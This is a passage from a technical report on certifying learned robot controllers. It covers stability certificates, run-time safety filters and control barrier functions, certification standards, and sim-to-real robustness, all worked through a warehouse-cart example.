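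Reliable training doesn't guarantee fast verification, either. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, and training succeeded from all four random starts. Verification took less than a second for a pendulum, but for a SCARA arm, a type common on assembly lines, checking the main condition took 5.1 hours on a graphics processor. Doubling one setting of the function V raised that time to 9.5 hours. Before training starts, a developer can choose the setting that makes verification faster.

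### Checking only the corners

A more radical option is to build the controller so that the proof needs only a few calculations. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) do this for limits that require a quantity to stay below a threshold d. They place a buffer just in front of the limit and force the policy to be affine inside it, meaning that its output is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. An existing algorithm, POLICE, achieves this by shifting each layer of the network so that every neuron stays either on or off throughout the buffer. Outside the buffer the policy need not be affine, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the network.

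Say the cart must not pass the edge of the loading dock at 10 m, and the policy sets its speed directly. The buffer runs from 9.8 to 10 m, which is wide enough that a cart moving at 2 m/s cannot jump over it in one control step of 0.1 seconds. The cart's response inside the buffer is roughly affine too, with an error of at most ε = 0.05 m/s. The developers then check one condition at both ends of the buffer:

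speed towards the dock ≤ −2ε = −0.1 m/s.

The cart must be backing away at 0.1 m/s or more at both ends of the buffer. The affine approximation of its speed is off by no more than 0.05 m/s, so it is at most −0.05 m/s at both ends. Between the ends, the approximation is a weighted average of its two end values, so it is also at most −0.05 m/s there. The true speed therefore can't be positive anywhere in the buffer, and calculating it at the two ends is enough to prove that the cart cannot advance.

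With n state variables, a box-shaped buffer has 2ⁿ corners. The pole on a cart has 16 and a robot arm described by 10 variables has 1,024, both of which a computer can handle easily. A four-legged robot with 36 variables would have about 69 billion.

The method doesn't require equations of motion, only a simulator or robot that the developers can sample. But the proof depends on ε, which the developers estimate from samples. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails, as Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for ε has the same weakness as evidence from testing, because the largest error seen in the samples may not be the largest possible. The theorem also assumes that the robot's motion contains no randomness.

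In simulation, the team trained a seven-jointed arm to reach a target without entering a forbidden box above it. Training took about 150,000 simulator steps, compared with around 250,000 for a competing method with a learned safety certificate. In 500 test runs, the arm never entered the box and reached the target 93.4 per cent of the time. The competing method reached the target without entering the box in 86.2 per cent of runs. Constrained policy optimisation stayed out of the box in 90 per cent of runs but reached the target in only 2 per cent. The theorem covers a single flat limit and doesn't obviously extend to a box. Without the theorem, 500 clean runs show only that the arm enters the box in fewer than 6 runs in 1,000.

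The affine shape doesn't produce safe behaviour by itself. When the researchers removed the violation penalty from the reward, the arm stayed out of the box in only 42 per cent of runs. Training has to find a policy that passes the corner check, and it isn't guaranteed to.

A real cart sets its acceleration rather than its speed, so it can't stop at once when it enters the buffer. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), by the same team, extends the method to such cases. The permitted speed falls linearly from the start of the buffer to zero at the limit. For a buffer of length L and an entry speed v, the policy must be able to brake at v²/L on entry. With brakes that deliver 2 m/s², a cart moving at 2 m/s needs a buffer of at least 2 m, twice the 1 m in which it could actually stop, so the simpler proof requires more floor space. In simulation,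 the method kept a balancing pole within its limit and landed a space shuttle model with three state variables. However, the guarantee applies only to runs that enter the buffer below the permitted speed and stay within its other limits.

### Proofs for random motion

Floors vary and wind gusts, so a proof for perfectly predictable motion leaves something out. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train certificates for robots whose equations of motion include random noise. The developers have to know both the equations and the size of the noise. The certificate V must satisfy four conditions:

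- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
- V falls on average from every state that is neither in the goal nor unsafe.

The probability that the robot reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state is then at least 1 − 1/β. When β is 20, for example, V is at least 20 in every unsafe state. If more than one run in 20 reached an unsafe state, the average of V would exceed 1, which is impossible because it starts at 1 or below and can only fall.

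As in CT-BaB, the algorithm divides the states into cells, computes bounds for each cell and trains on the violations. It splits only the worst cells and merges neighbours that meet the conditions with room to spare. When the total error reaches zero, the conditions are proved everywhere, so no separate verification is needed. The drawback is that a certifier has to trust the training program as it would a verifier. An assessor could reduce this dependence by recomputing the final bounds with another tool.

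Training time grows steeply with the number of state variables. For a standard random process under a fixed law of motion, training a certificate took 14 seconds with two variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. An earlier method, which trains on samples and checks afterwards, ran out of memory with three variables, but it was three times faster on a pendulum with two.

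Training a controller along with the certificate is harder. For a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight, training took 23 hours with only three state variables. Kong and colleagues required a success probability of 95 per cent in every such test. A warehouse cart with that guarantee could still fail on 10 of its 200 daily missions. Matching performance level d would take a β of about 8 million, and a network whose output must rise that steeply is presumably much harder to bound.

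For larger systems, the team offers a version that takes less computation, checking random states instead of cells. It handled 10 variables in 94 seconds with a million samples, and established with near certainty that the conditions hold in all but 0.013 per cent of states. The method put the probability of success above 99.999 per cent, but that figure is valid only if the conditions hold in the remaining states too, which a robot may well pass through.

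### Does the total work fall?

Shi and colleagues timed both training and verification for CT-BaB and for the method of Yang and colleagues, so readers can check whether CT-BaB reduces total computing time or only shifts it from verification to training.

| System | Yang and colleagues: training + verification | CT-BaB: training + verification | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min + 33 s | 1.7 min + 2 s | −81% |
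| Pendulum, estimated state | 7.3 min + 94 s | 11.8 min + 5 s | +35% |
| Vehicle on a path | 12.4 min + 39 s | 3.3 min + 3 s | −74% |
| Planar quadrotor | 8.1 min + 1.1 hours | 1.5 hours + 49 s | +22% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 7.5 min + 8.9 hours | 2.0 hours + 0.8 hours | −69% |

Total training and verification time fell for three systems and rose for two. On the ordinary quadrotor, verification became about 80 times faster, but longer training slightly increased the total. On the lidar version, the largest system, verification became 11 times faster and the total fell by a factor of 3.2. CT-BaB also verified a larger region in each case. If the lidar result is typical of larger systems, the time savings would grow with difficulty, but one system is weak evidence for a trend.

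The financial savings are negligible. The lidar version saves about six hours of computing, worth perhaps $20 at typical server prices. The European Commission estimated that a notified body's assessment costs €25,000 or more. Faster verification matters to a robot maker mainly if it makes a proof possible at all, or lets engineers try several designs in a day.

Expert time could matter more, but these experiments did not measure it. Yang and colleagues had to use a classical controller to select states that the region should include. CT-BaB skips this step, and its developers adjusted only one setting per system, the share of states that the region should cover. The two-stage method needs less tuning than its predecessors, according to Li and colleagues, but someone still has to carefully choose the weights of its error terms and the time steps of the simulation. CT-BaB, the two-stage method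 and Kong and colleagues' method also start from written equations of motion, which an engineer has to derive and justify for each robot.

The number of state variables remains the main limit. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) still describes joint training and formal certification as challenging, and it too assumes known equations. The largest stability proof in these experiments covers eight variables, four of which describe estimation errors, while a four-legged robot has 36 variables excluding estimation errors.

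## Can a run-time safety filter spare the learned controller from certification?

Stability proofs for learned controllers have only covered systems with up to about eight state variables, so a maker may prefer to prove nothing about the network and instead put a small conventional program between it and the motors. This run-time safety filter checks each command and replaces any that would break a constraint. If the filter works, the warehouse cart keeps its distance from people whatever the network outputs. The maker could then, in principle, certify the filter without certifying the network's 4,417 weights.

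Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats it as a practical complement to testing and proof while realistic learned systems cannot be completely verified.

### A switch with a trusted fallback

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 and described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". A learned controller drives the robot most of the time. A monitor watches the robot, and a switch hands control to a simple fallback controller when safety is at risk. The maker must be able to trust the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but doesn't need to trust the learned controller.

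For the cart, the obvious fallback is full braking. Suppose the cart is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a person 1.5 m away, and its network commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Ten times a second, the monitor checks whether the cart could follow the command for another tenth of a second and still stop at least 0.3 m from the person. It accepts the command three times. By then the cart is 1.03 m from the person and moving at 1.65 m/s, and a fourth acceleration would leave too little room to stop. The switch applies the brakes instead, and the cart stops 0.35 m from the person.

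The safety argument doesn't depend on the network. The cart starts in a state from which braking works, the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, and braking keeps the cart within these states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version of this argument and describes two ways to run the check. Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, as with d ≥ v²/4 + 0.3. For more complicated robots, the on-board computer can simulate the fallback manoeuvre before accepting a command. The simulation has to be accurate for the whole manoeuvre, which is harder for longer manoeuvres.

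On-board checks can even make it unnecessary to trust the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof about the fallback with checks at run time. The fallback proposes manoeuvres meant to end in a safe state, and if a new proposal fails the check, the robot carries out the last one that passed. In one case study, the scheme used neural networks to provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

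A fallback that engineers can prove safe only in a small region restricts the learned controller, because the robot has to switch to the fallback at the edge of that region even if it is in no danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tries to enlarge the region for mobile robots. The software computes the region for the current situation as the robot runs, and can switch between several fallbacks. It kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and when the main controller was a network trained by imitation.

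### What certifiers have accepted

In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM published F3269, a run-time assurance standard for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the kind of evidence that DO-178C requires for every piece of software. A developer can use a function for which such evidence is impossible to obtain, as long as an assured filter bounds its behaviour.

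Nagarajan and colleagues, who include a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain that under the draft of that edition, the filter's parts need the same assurance level the complex function would have needed. If a mistake by the cart's speed controller called for level A, the monitor, switch and fallback would all have to meet level A. The assurance work therefore moves from the network to the much smaller filter.

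The maker also has to show that, in every condition where the learned controller may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the maker has to add it or rule out operation in that condition. Suppose the cart's brakes deliver only 1 m/s² on a wet floor. The stopping distance is then v²/2 instead of v²/4, so the maker has to give the filter a stricter rule for wet floors or keep the cart off them.

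Trusted parts may not use untrusted data without a check. If a conventional laser scanner measures the distance d, the network that drives the cart can stay outside the trusted part. But if a second network estimates d from camera images, the filter depends on that second network, and the maker has to provide evidence that it is reliable or check its output against another sensor.

The standard is a proposed route to approval. ASTM only anticipates that it will provide a way to accept functions that are hard to certify. The examples that Nagarajan and colleagues describe in detail are a design for an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, an experimental aircraft with a human safety pilot, and a feasibility study for cargo drones. None of these is a precedent for certifying a product with a learned controller.

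The best precedent in operational use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), introduced on F-16 fighter jets in 2014. It predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled level and pulled up, and starts this manoeuvre when the path comes too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS shows that an operator will let a filter override the main controller of a fast aircraft. However, the controller it overrides is a trained pilot, and the jets are military, so no civil authority had to decide whether the filter could replace evidence about a neural network.

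EU machinery law is more favourable to this architecture. A learned speed controller probably does not need assessment by a notified body if a conventional scanner and a hand-written filter stop the cart for people. The maker still has to assess the risks of the whole cart, including those the filter does not address.

### A control barrier function for the cart

A Simplex switch lets the cart accelerate towards a person and then brakes as hard as it can. Many filters correct the command gradually instead, using a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is non-negative when the state is safe, and that yields a condition on actions which keeps it non-negative. For the cart, let

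h = d − 0.3 − v²/4.

This is the distance that would be left beyond the 0.3 m margin if the cart braked fully now. Hobbs and colleagues derive a function of the same form for a car driving towards a wall.

The filter allows h to shrink, but only in proportion to its current value:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall approaches zero too, so it never becomes negative.

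If the person stands still, d shrinks at the rate v. The speed changes at the rate u, the cart's acceleration, so v²/4 changes at the rate (v/2)u. The condition becomes

−v − (v/2)u ≥ −αh, or u ≤ 2(αh/v − 1).

In the example above, d = 1.5 m and v = 1.5 m/s, so h is 0.6375 m. With α = 2 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is 2 × (2 × 0.6375/1.5 − 1) = −0.3 m/s². The network proposed +0.5, so the filter changes this to −0.3 and the cart slows gently. The filter would have left a proposal of −1 unchanged. As the cart gets closer, the limit tightens, and after 0.3 seconds the filter requires braking at 1 m/s².

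Full braking (u = −2) satisfies the condition while h is at least zero, because the limit, 2αh/v − 2, is then never below −2. The filter therefore always has a valid command available, provided that the brakes deliver 2 m/s² and the person stands still. Under full braking h does not change, because the formula already subtracts the braking distance.

A person who walks towards the cart at speed w breaks this argument. The distance now shrinks at v + w, so under full braking h falls at the rate w. Once h reaches zero, no command can keep it from becoming negative. The engineers can repair the function by also setting aside the distance the person covers while the cart brakes, which is wv/2:

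h = d − 0.3 − v²/4 − wv/2, with u ≤ 2(αh/(v + w) − 1).

Full braking then satisfies the condition again for anyone who walks no faster than w, but the cart must drive more slowly. With w = 1 m/s, a cart 1.5 m from a person may drive at no more than 1.41 m/s, so the cart in the example is already too fast.

The choice of α affects when the filter intervenes. With the original function and α = 4, the limit in the example is +1.4 m/s², and the network's command passes unchanged. With α = 1, the limit is −1.15 m/s², so the cart brakes quite hard while it still has 64 cm to spare. In theory every positive α is safe, but a real computer acts in steps, and a large α leaves less room for delay.

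Gradual correction should avoid chatter, the rapid alternation between two controllers that wears out motors. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switches and describe barrier filters as smooth, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters that optimise the command on board. Both can be right, because a filter that is smooth in theory may still jump back and forth when it runs in discrete steps.

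### Filtering a humanoid

The cart's filter is a single comparison because the cart has one command and one rule, but a humanoid has to meet dozens of limits at once. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) built a filter for the Unitree H1, which has 19 joints. The filter solves a small optimisation problem 400 times a second to find joint accelerations that satisfy every limit and stay as close as possible to the walking policy's command. One variant measures closeness by motor torque, the other by acceleration.

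| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque variant | Filter, acceleration variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

*Violations per second on the real robot, in runs of about a minute.*

Total violations fell by 92 per cent with the better variant, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque-limit violations, which a simple cap on the motor commands could also have prevented. Speed-limit violations hardly changed, and with the acceleration variant they rose. The filter removed every violation in simulation, so the remaining ones on the real robot probably come from differences between the robot and its model.

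The researchers trained the policy with a constraint-aware method that ends training runs at random when the robot breaks a limit. Although this training included the torque limits, the policy still broke them about nine times a second on the real robot. The filter prevented this without any retraining.

On a seven-joint Kinova arm, the team added the filter to a publicly available control policy that others had trained without safety limits. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered a shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits. Under normal conditions, filtered movements differed from unfiltered ones no more than unfiltered movements differed from one another.

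### Restricting the commands themselves

Developers can also define the policy's output so that it contains no bad commands for a filter to correct. Liu, Bou Ammar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*. They add a slack variable to each limit, which measures how much room is left, and this turns the limit into an equation relating the slack to the robot's state. The states that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The policy chooses only how to move along that surface, and a formula converts its choice into a motor command.

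In a simplified version for the cart, the policy would put out a number z between 0 and 1 instead of an acceleration. The formula would be

u = 2(αhz/v − 1).

A z of 0 means full braking and a z of 1 means the highest acceleration that the barrier condition permits. At 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s, the policy can choose any acceleration from −2 to −0.3 m/s². Near the limit, h approaches zero and every choice of z leads to full braking. The policy can therefore try random actions from the start of training without breaking the rule, which would be valuable for a robot that learns outside a simulator. Liu and colleagues demonstrated their method on a real robot that plays air hockey. Muraccioli and colleagues consider such methods hard to apply in practice because they depend on highly accurate models.

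A third approach projects each command onto a permitted set with a formula instead of solving an optimisation program. *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a simulated arm that inserts pegs, meshes gears and threads nuts. The force at the wrist must not exceed 5 N, or 10 N in a second set of tests. The arm's low-level controller acts like a spring, and the filter uses that controller's settings. On each axis, the commanded force is roughly c + ma, where a is the network's command, c is the force from the arm's current position and motion, and m is the spring's response.

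For peg insertion with a 5 N force limit, the team reserves 0.784 N for differences between the calculated and measured force. That leaves 4.216 N, or 2.43 N on each of the three axes. If c is 1 N and m is 4 N, a may lie between −0.86 and 0.36, ignoring some smaller corrections, so if the network proposes 0.8, the arm executes 0.36. The full method also limits how fast the arm approaches a part. When the researchers removed this speed limit and retrained the network, the share of runs that completed the peg task within the force limit fell from 97.6 to 56.0 per cent.

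With the full projection and a planner that also uses depth images, the arm completed 98.1 per cent of peg insertions, 94.8 per cent of gear tasks and 89.2 per cent of nut tasks within 5 N. It never exceeded that limit in 640 runs of each task. The same planner without the projection completed nearly all tasks but stayed within 5 N in at most 0.6 per cent of runs.

The projection formula leaves less software to certify than the humanoid's filter does. The filter has to solve an optimisation program, so the maker must certify the solver too. The formula needs little more than arithmetic and a comparison on each axis.

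### Does the network come to depend on the filter?

Bagci and colleagues also took networks they had trained with the projection and ran them without it. The share of runs that succeeded within the force limit fell to 0.9 per cent or less on every task. The comparison at 10 N is more informative than the one at 5 N, which shows little because networks that had never used the projection scored no better.

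| Planner with depth images, 10 N limit | Peg | Gear | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the projection | 98.0% | 95.0% | 91.9% |
| Trained with it, run without it | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained and run without it | 44.7% | 11.6% | 17.7% |

*Share of runs that completed the task within the force limit.*

Training with the projection filter also made the network more dangerous once the filter was removed. Its total excess force over a run was then 18 to 78 times that of the network trained without the filter.

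The likely reason is that the network had no incentive to stay within the limit. If the highest permitted command is 0.36, proposals of 0.4 and 1.0 have the same effect, so training does not favour the smaller one. The reward included a penalty for high forces, but the projection kept the forces so low that the penalty rarely applied. In the tests, the filter changed the network's movement command in 94.6 to 99.4 per cent of control steps, which makes it effectively part of the controller. A cart trained in the same way might learn to command full acceleration constantly and rely on the filter for all braking.

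A policy trained on a constraint manifold depends completely on the manifold's formula, because without that formula the policy's output has no meaning as a motor command. At the other extreme, the humanoid's walking policy was trained without the filter, so removing the filter only restores the original behaviour.

Training with a filter need not make a policy depend on it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that policies learned to avoid unnecessary overrides by their filter. This may depend on how much an override reduces the policy's reward. If the filter stops the cart abruptly and delays the delivery, the policy gets more reward by slowing down early, but it loses nothing by relying on a filter that trims its commands smoothly. Developers could presumably reduce dependence by subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each correction. In that study, however, the filter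 and its fallback are also learned, which gives up the advantage of having a conventional program to certify.

Makers have a good reason to train with the filter anyway. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that it speeds up learning, improves the final performance of the filtered robot and reduces chatter. In the assembly tests, adding the projection only after training gave success rates of 55 per cent for gears and 48 per cent for nuts, compared with 93 and 90 per cent when it was used from the start of training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter need not lower the best performance a policy can reach. All of these results apply to the robot with its filter on. The gain is also in performance rather than safety, since the arm exceeded the force limit in none of 1,920 gear runs with either kind of training.

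Under the logic of ASTM F3269, the network may depend on the filter because the safety case doesn't rely on the network. But this dependence removes a second layer of protection. Suppose the cart's filter fails once in a million hours, and a self-test stops the cart an hour later. About one such failure in 100 would lead to a violation if the network on its own breaks the safe-distance rule once in 100 hours, but almost every failure would if the network leaves all the braking to the filter. Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A certifier who wants that confidence should ask for simulated tests with the filter switched off, which cost little.

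### How cheap is the filter to certify?

The cart's filter might need only 300 lines of code, even with sensor checks and self-tests. At the rates Synopsys gives for avionics software, certifying it would cost $7,500 to $30,000. This would produce evidence about the cart's behaviour, which certifying the code that runs the network does not. The filter can also stay the same when the maker retrains the network, which is the main saving ASTM advertises.

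Verification of such code is also getting cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs run to 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library. No assessor could read them, but this isn't necessary because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is wrong, so mistakes by the AI that wrote it don't matter. Most tools that verify neural networks do not yet supply proofs that others can check in this way.

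These proofs cover less than a certifier would want for a filter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the programs are proved to exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs below 64 MB and in a modelled computing environment. Such a proof would still be useful for the cart, because the formula u ≤ 2(αh/v − 1) divides by v and a careless program could crash whenever the cart stands still. The maker would also need a proof that the code enforces the right limit, which somebody must first specify. Kleppmann expects specification to become the main difficulty once proofs are cheap. For the cart, specifying the limit includes choosing the walking speed w, which no proof checker can do.

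Hobbs and colleagues also warn that adding run-time assurance, such as a safety filter, can increase a system's cost, its complexity, the number of parts that can fail and even the amount of evidence needed for certification. They advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. A maker whose carts only have to drive straight aisles and stop for people may be better off without a learned controller.

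### When no command is valid

The guarantee of a barrier filter holds only while at least one command satisfies all its conditions. The cart's function ensures this by setting aside the braking distance, but a second rule can undo it. If the load slides off when the cart brakes harder than 1.5 m/s², the engineers might add the rule u ≥ −1.5. Close to a person, the barrier condition demands −2, and the filter has no valid command. The engineers have to combine the rules by assuming the gentler braking from the start:

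h = d − 0.3 − v²/3.

For a humanoid, nobody has found such a simple way to combine all the limits. Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter on simulated uneven ground. The torque variant had no valid command in about 5 per cent of cases, and the acceleration variant had none in about 11 per cent. For those cases they tried two emergency measures, damping the joints or returning control to the policy with capped torques. Neither comes with a guarantee, and the choice made no clear difference to how long the robot kept walking.

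The assembly arm had the same problem less often. In 1.6 to 6.7 per cent of control steps, the final adjustment that keeps the command in range overrode the force calculation, so the mathematical bound did not apply. Bagci and colleagues measured no excess force in these steps either, but a safety case would have to present that result as evidence from testing. By the 3/T rule, 640 runs without a violation show only that fewer than about 5 in 1,000 runs exceed the limit.

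### Needless stops and hazards without a rule

A filter that is certain to stop the cart in time will also stop it when there would have been no collision. If the rule assumes that people walk at 1 m/s, the cart may not exceed 0.95 m/s when it is 1 m from a person. It has to slow down for everyone it passes at that distance in an aisle, although hardly anyone will step in front of it.

Such interventions can themselves become a safety problem. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions below two other requirements, doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch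 the system off. Warehouse staff could react the same way to carts that keep stopping for no visible reason.

The most serious limitation is that the filter guards only against hazards covered by its rules. In simulation, Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the humanoid to walk fast on flat ground. Without the filter, every run ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or brought its own parts too close together, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, neither happened, but every run ended in a fall after about 3 seconds. The filter enforced its rules, but none of them required the robot to stay upright. A fall is much more dangerous to a person standing next to the robot than a joint that moves a degree too far.

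A rule for balance is also hard to add, because a robot that can fall over has no fallback as simple as braking. The cart can brake, but its filter covers only the distance to people. The network could still make the cart block a fire exit, or take a bend so fast that the load slides off, while keeping a safe distance from people. The maker can certify the filter instead of the network for the hazard of running into someone. For every other hazard the network can cause, the maker needs another rule in the filter, a mechanical safeguard such as a strap for the load, or evidence about the network itself.

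## Do the guarantees hold on a physical robot?

The guarantees from proofs, constrained training and safety filters assume that the robot moves as its model predicts, that its sensors are accurate and that the constraint describes the actual hazard. Mathematics can't establish any of this, so the maker needs evidence from the physical robot.

### Weaker brakes than the model assumes

On the dusty floor from the section on proof, the warehouse cart's brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. When braking from speed v, the cart therefore needs v²/12 more room than its rule allows for. From 2 m/s that is 0.33 m, so the cart overruns its 0.3 m margin by 3 cm and touches the person at about 0.3 m/s. From 1.5 m/s it is only 0.19 m, which is within the margin. The extra distance exceeds the margin only above 1.9 m/s, so a team that tested the weak brakes only at 1.5 m/s would see no contact and might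 wrongly conclude that the rule is safe.

A barrier filter doesn't solve this, because its formula also assumes the brakes can slow the cart at 2 m/s². Under full braking its function h should stay constant, but with the weaker brakes h falls by 25 cm for every metre the cart travels. The filter can detect the fall but can't stop it, because it is already commanding full braking.

The simplest remedy is to assume weak brakes from the start and require d ≥ v²/3 + 0.3. A cart 1.3 m from a person may then drive at 1.7 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The maker also needs new evidence that the brakes always deliver at least 1.5 m/s², which means measuring them on the worst permitted floor, with the heaviest load and worn pads.

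A single number can't express all the ways most robots differ from their simulators. *UniBYD* (2025) trained a robot hand that completed its tasks more than 95 per cent of the time in simulation but averaged 62 per cent on the real robot. The paper still calls the policy "inherently safe" on the real robot, because training kept its commands within the joints' limits. This is plausible for limits on the network's own output, which don't depend on physics, but it doesn't carry over to limits on contacts or forces.

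### Training with pessimistic physics

Developers usually prepare a policy for such differences through domain randomisation, training it in many simulations with different friction, masses and motor strengths. In constrained training, the limit then applies to the average over all these simulations, so a policy can meet it and still be dangerous in some of them. Suppose a tenth of the simulated carts have weak brakes and cause 0.1 contacts per mission, while the others cause none. The average is 0.01, which meets the cart's limit, but a real cart with weak brakes would cause ten times the permitted number.

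As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, proved a bound on the cost in the real world:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) · average mismatch.

The mismatch is the distance between the next states the simulator predicts and those that occur in reality. L measures how strongly the future cost depends on the state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the mismatch is multiplied by 99L, so even small errors per step can matter.

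Nobody can calculate the mismatch between the simulator and the real robot without data from the robot, so the SPiDR algorithm uses the variance between simulators as a substitute. At each training step, it runs several copies of the simulator with different physics from the same state and action. It then adds the variance of their predictions, multiplied by a weight λ that the developer chooses, to the safety cost. In the SPiDR paper's simulated tests, eight copies were enough to keep the safety cost within its limit, and training took slightly longer.

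Suppose three copies of the cart have brakes that deliver 75, 100 and 125 per cent of the commanded force. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s and the commanded braking is 2 m/s², the predicted speeds after a tenth of a second are 1.85, 1.80 and 1.75 m/s, a variance of 0.0025. Braking half as hard quarters the variance at each step but takes twice as many steps, so the total penalty halves. The penalty therefore favours braking early and gently, because the predicted speed then depends less on the strength of the brakes.

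The team trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on two real robots. On the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, each policy had ten trials. The team measured safety by counting the control steps in which any joint exceeded 75 per cent of its permitted angle, because legs that swing too far can hit each other. On a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target, each policy had five trials.

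SPiDR's policies met the limit on both robots, while policies from ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly broke it on both robots. SPiDR's caution reduced performance only a little. The Go1 lost about as much reward in the move to reality as it did with ordinary domain randomisation, and the car did better because it no longer overshot its target. Setting a stricter limit in simulation, even zero, was not enough on its own to keep the real car within the original limit.

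These results are unusually direct, but they are weaker than the theorem suggests. The theorem requires a penalty larger than the true mismatch, and the developer can't be sure of that in advance. The team starts with a high λ, tests the policy on the real robot, and lowers λ until the cost approaches the limit. The first test is safe only if the developer judged the simulator's accuracy correctly, and each new λ produces another policy to test. The limit also applies to the average cost, so individual runs can exceed it. Even if all ten trials of a policy had stayed within the limit, the policy could still exceed it in a quarter of runs.

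### Learning how the robot deviates

Another remedy is to measure the errors and correct for them. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, did this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid that is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 40 kg. A learned policy makes it walk at a commanded speed. SHIELD leaves the policy alone and changes the speed command, using a very simple model:

next position = position + Δt · (u + e).

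Here u is the commanded velocity and e is the error, the difference between the command and what the robot does. The researchers recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a network that uses the last four positions and commands to predict the average error and its spread.

SHIELD uses the average to correct the command. If the robot tends to walk 0.1 m/s too fast, SHIELD asks for 0.4 m/s to get 0.5. It uses the spread to tighten the barrier condition:

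h(expected next position) − k · variance ≥ q · h(current position).

The number k depends on how sharply h curves, and q lies between 0 and 1. The robot stays further from obstacles when its steps are less predictable.

The guarantee is a bound on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within K steps. In the team's simulations, K was ten and each step lasted 0.01 seconds, so the guarantee covered a tenth of a second. For longer periods, the bounds add up. If the designer accepts a risk of 1 per cent per tenth of a second, the bound reaches 100 per cent after ten seconds. Limiting the risk to 1 per cent over an eight-hour shift would require a bound of about 1 in 29 million for each tenth of a second. The proof also covers only one obstacle.

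On the real robot, the team used lidar to locate obstacles and kept the robot's centre of mass 0.38 m away from them. A run counted as a success if the robot passed the obstacles without touching them.

- When the robot followed the planned path without a filter, it did not completely avoid the obstacle.
- With a conventional barrier filter, it either collided or took almost twice as long to arrive, depending on how cautious the filter was.
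- With SHIELD, it passed without contact.

The robot also walked among pedestrians outdoors, with a person at a joystick. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of hardware runs or violations, so these trials show that the method can work but not how often it fails. Their only counts come from 100 simulated trials of a much simpler system, with 2,000 steps each. They report the share of unsafe steps, so we can't tell how many trials included a collision.

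The new evidence is quick to collect but limited. An error that occurs once every two minutes on average has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in six minutes of data. The team also recorded the data without obstacles nearby, although the filter matters most when it steers the robot around one. Each of the two walking controllers the team tried needed its own recording.

### A certified arm and its torque limits

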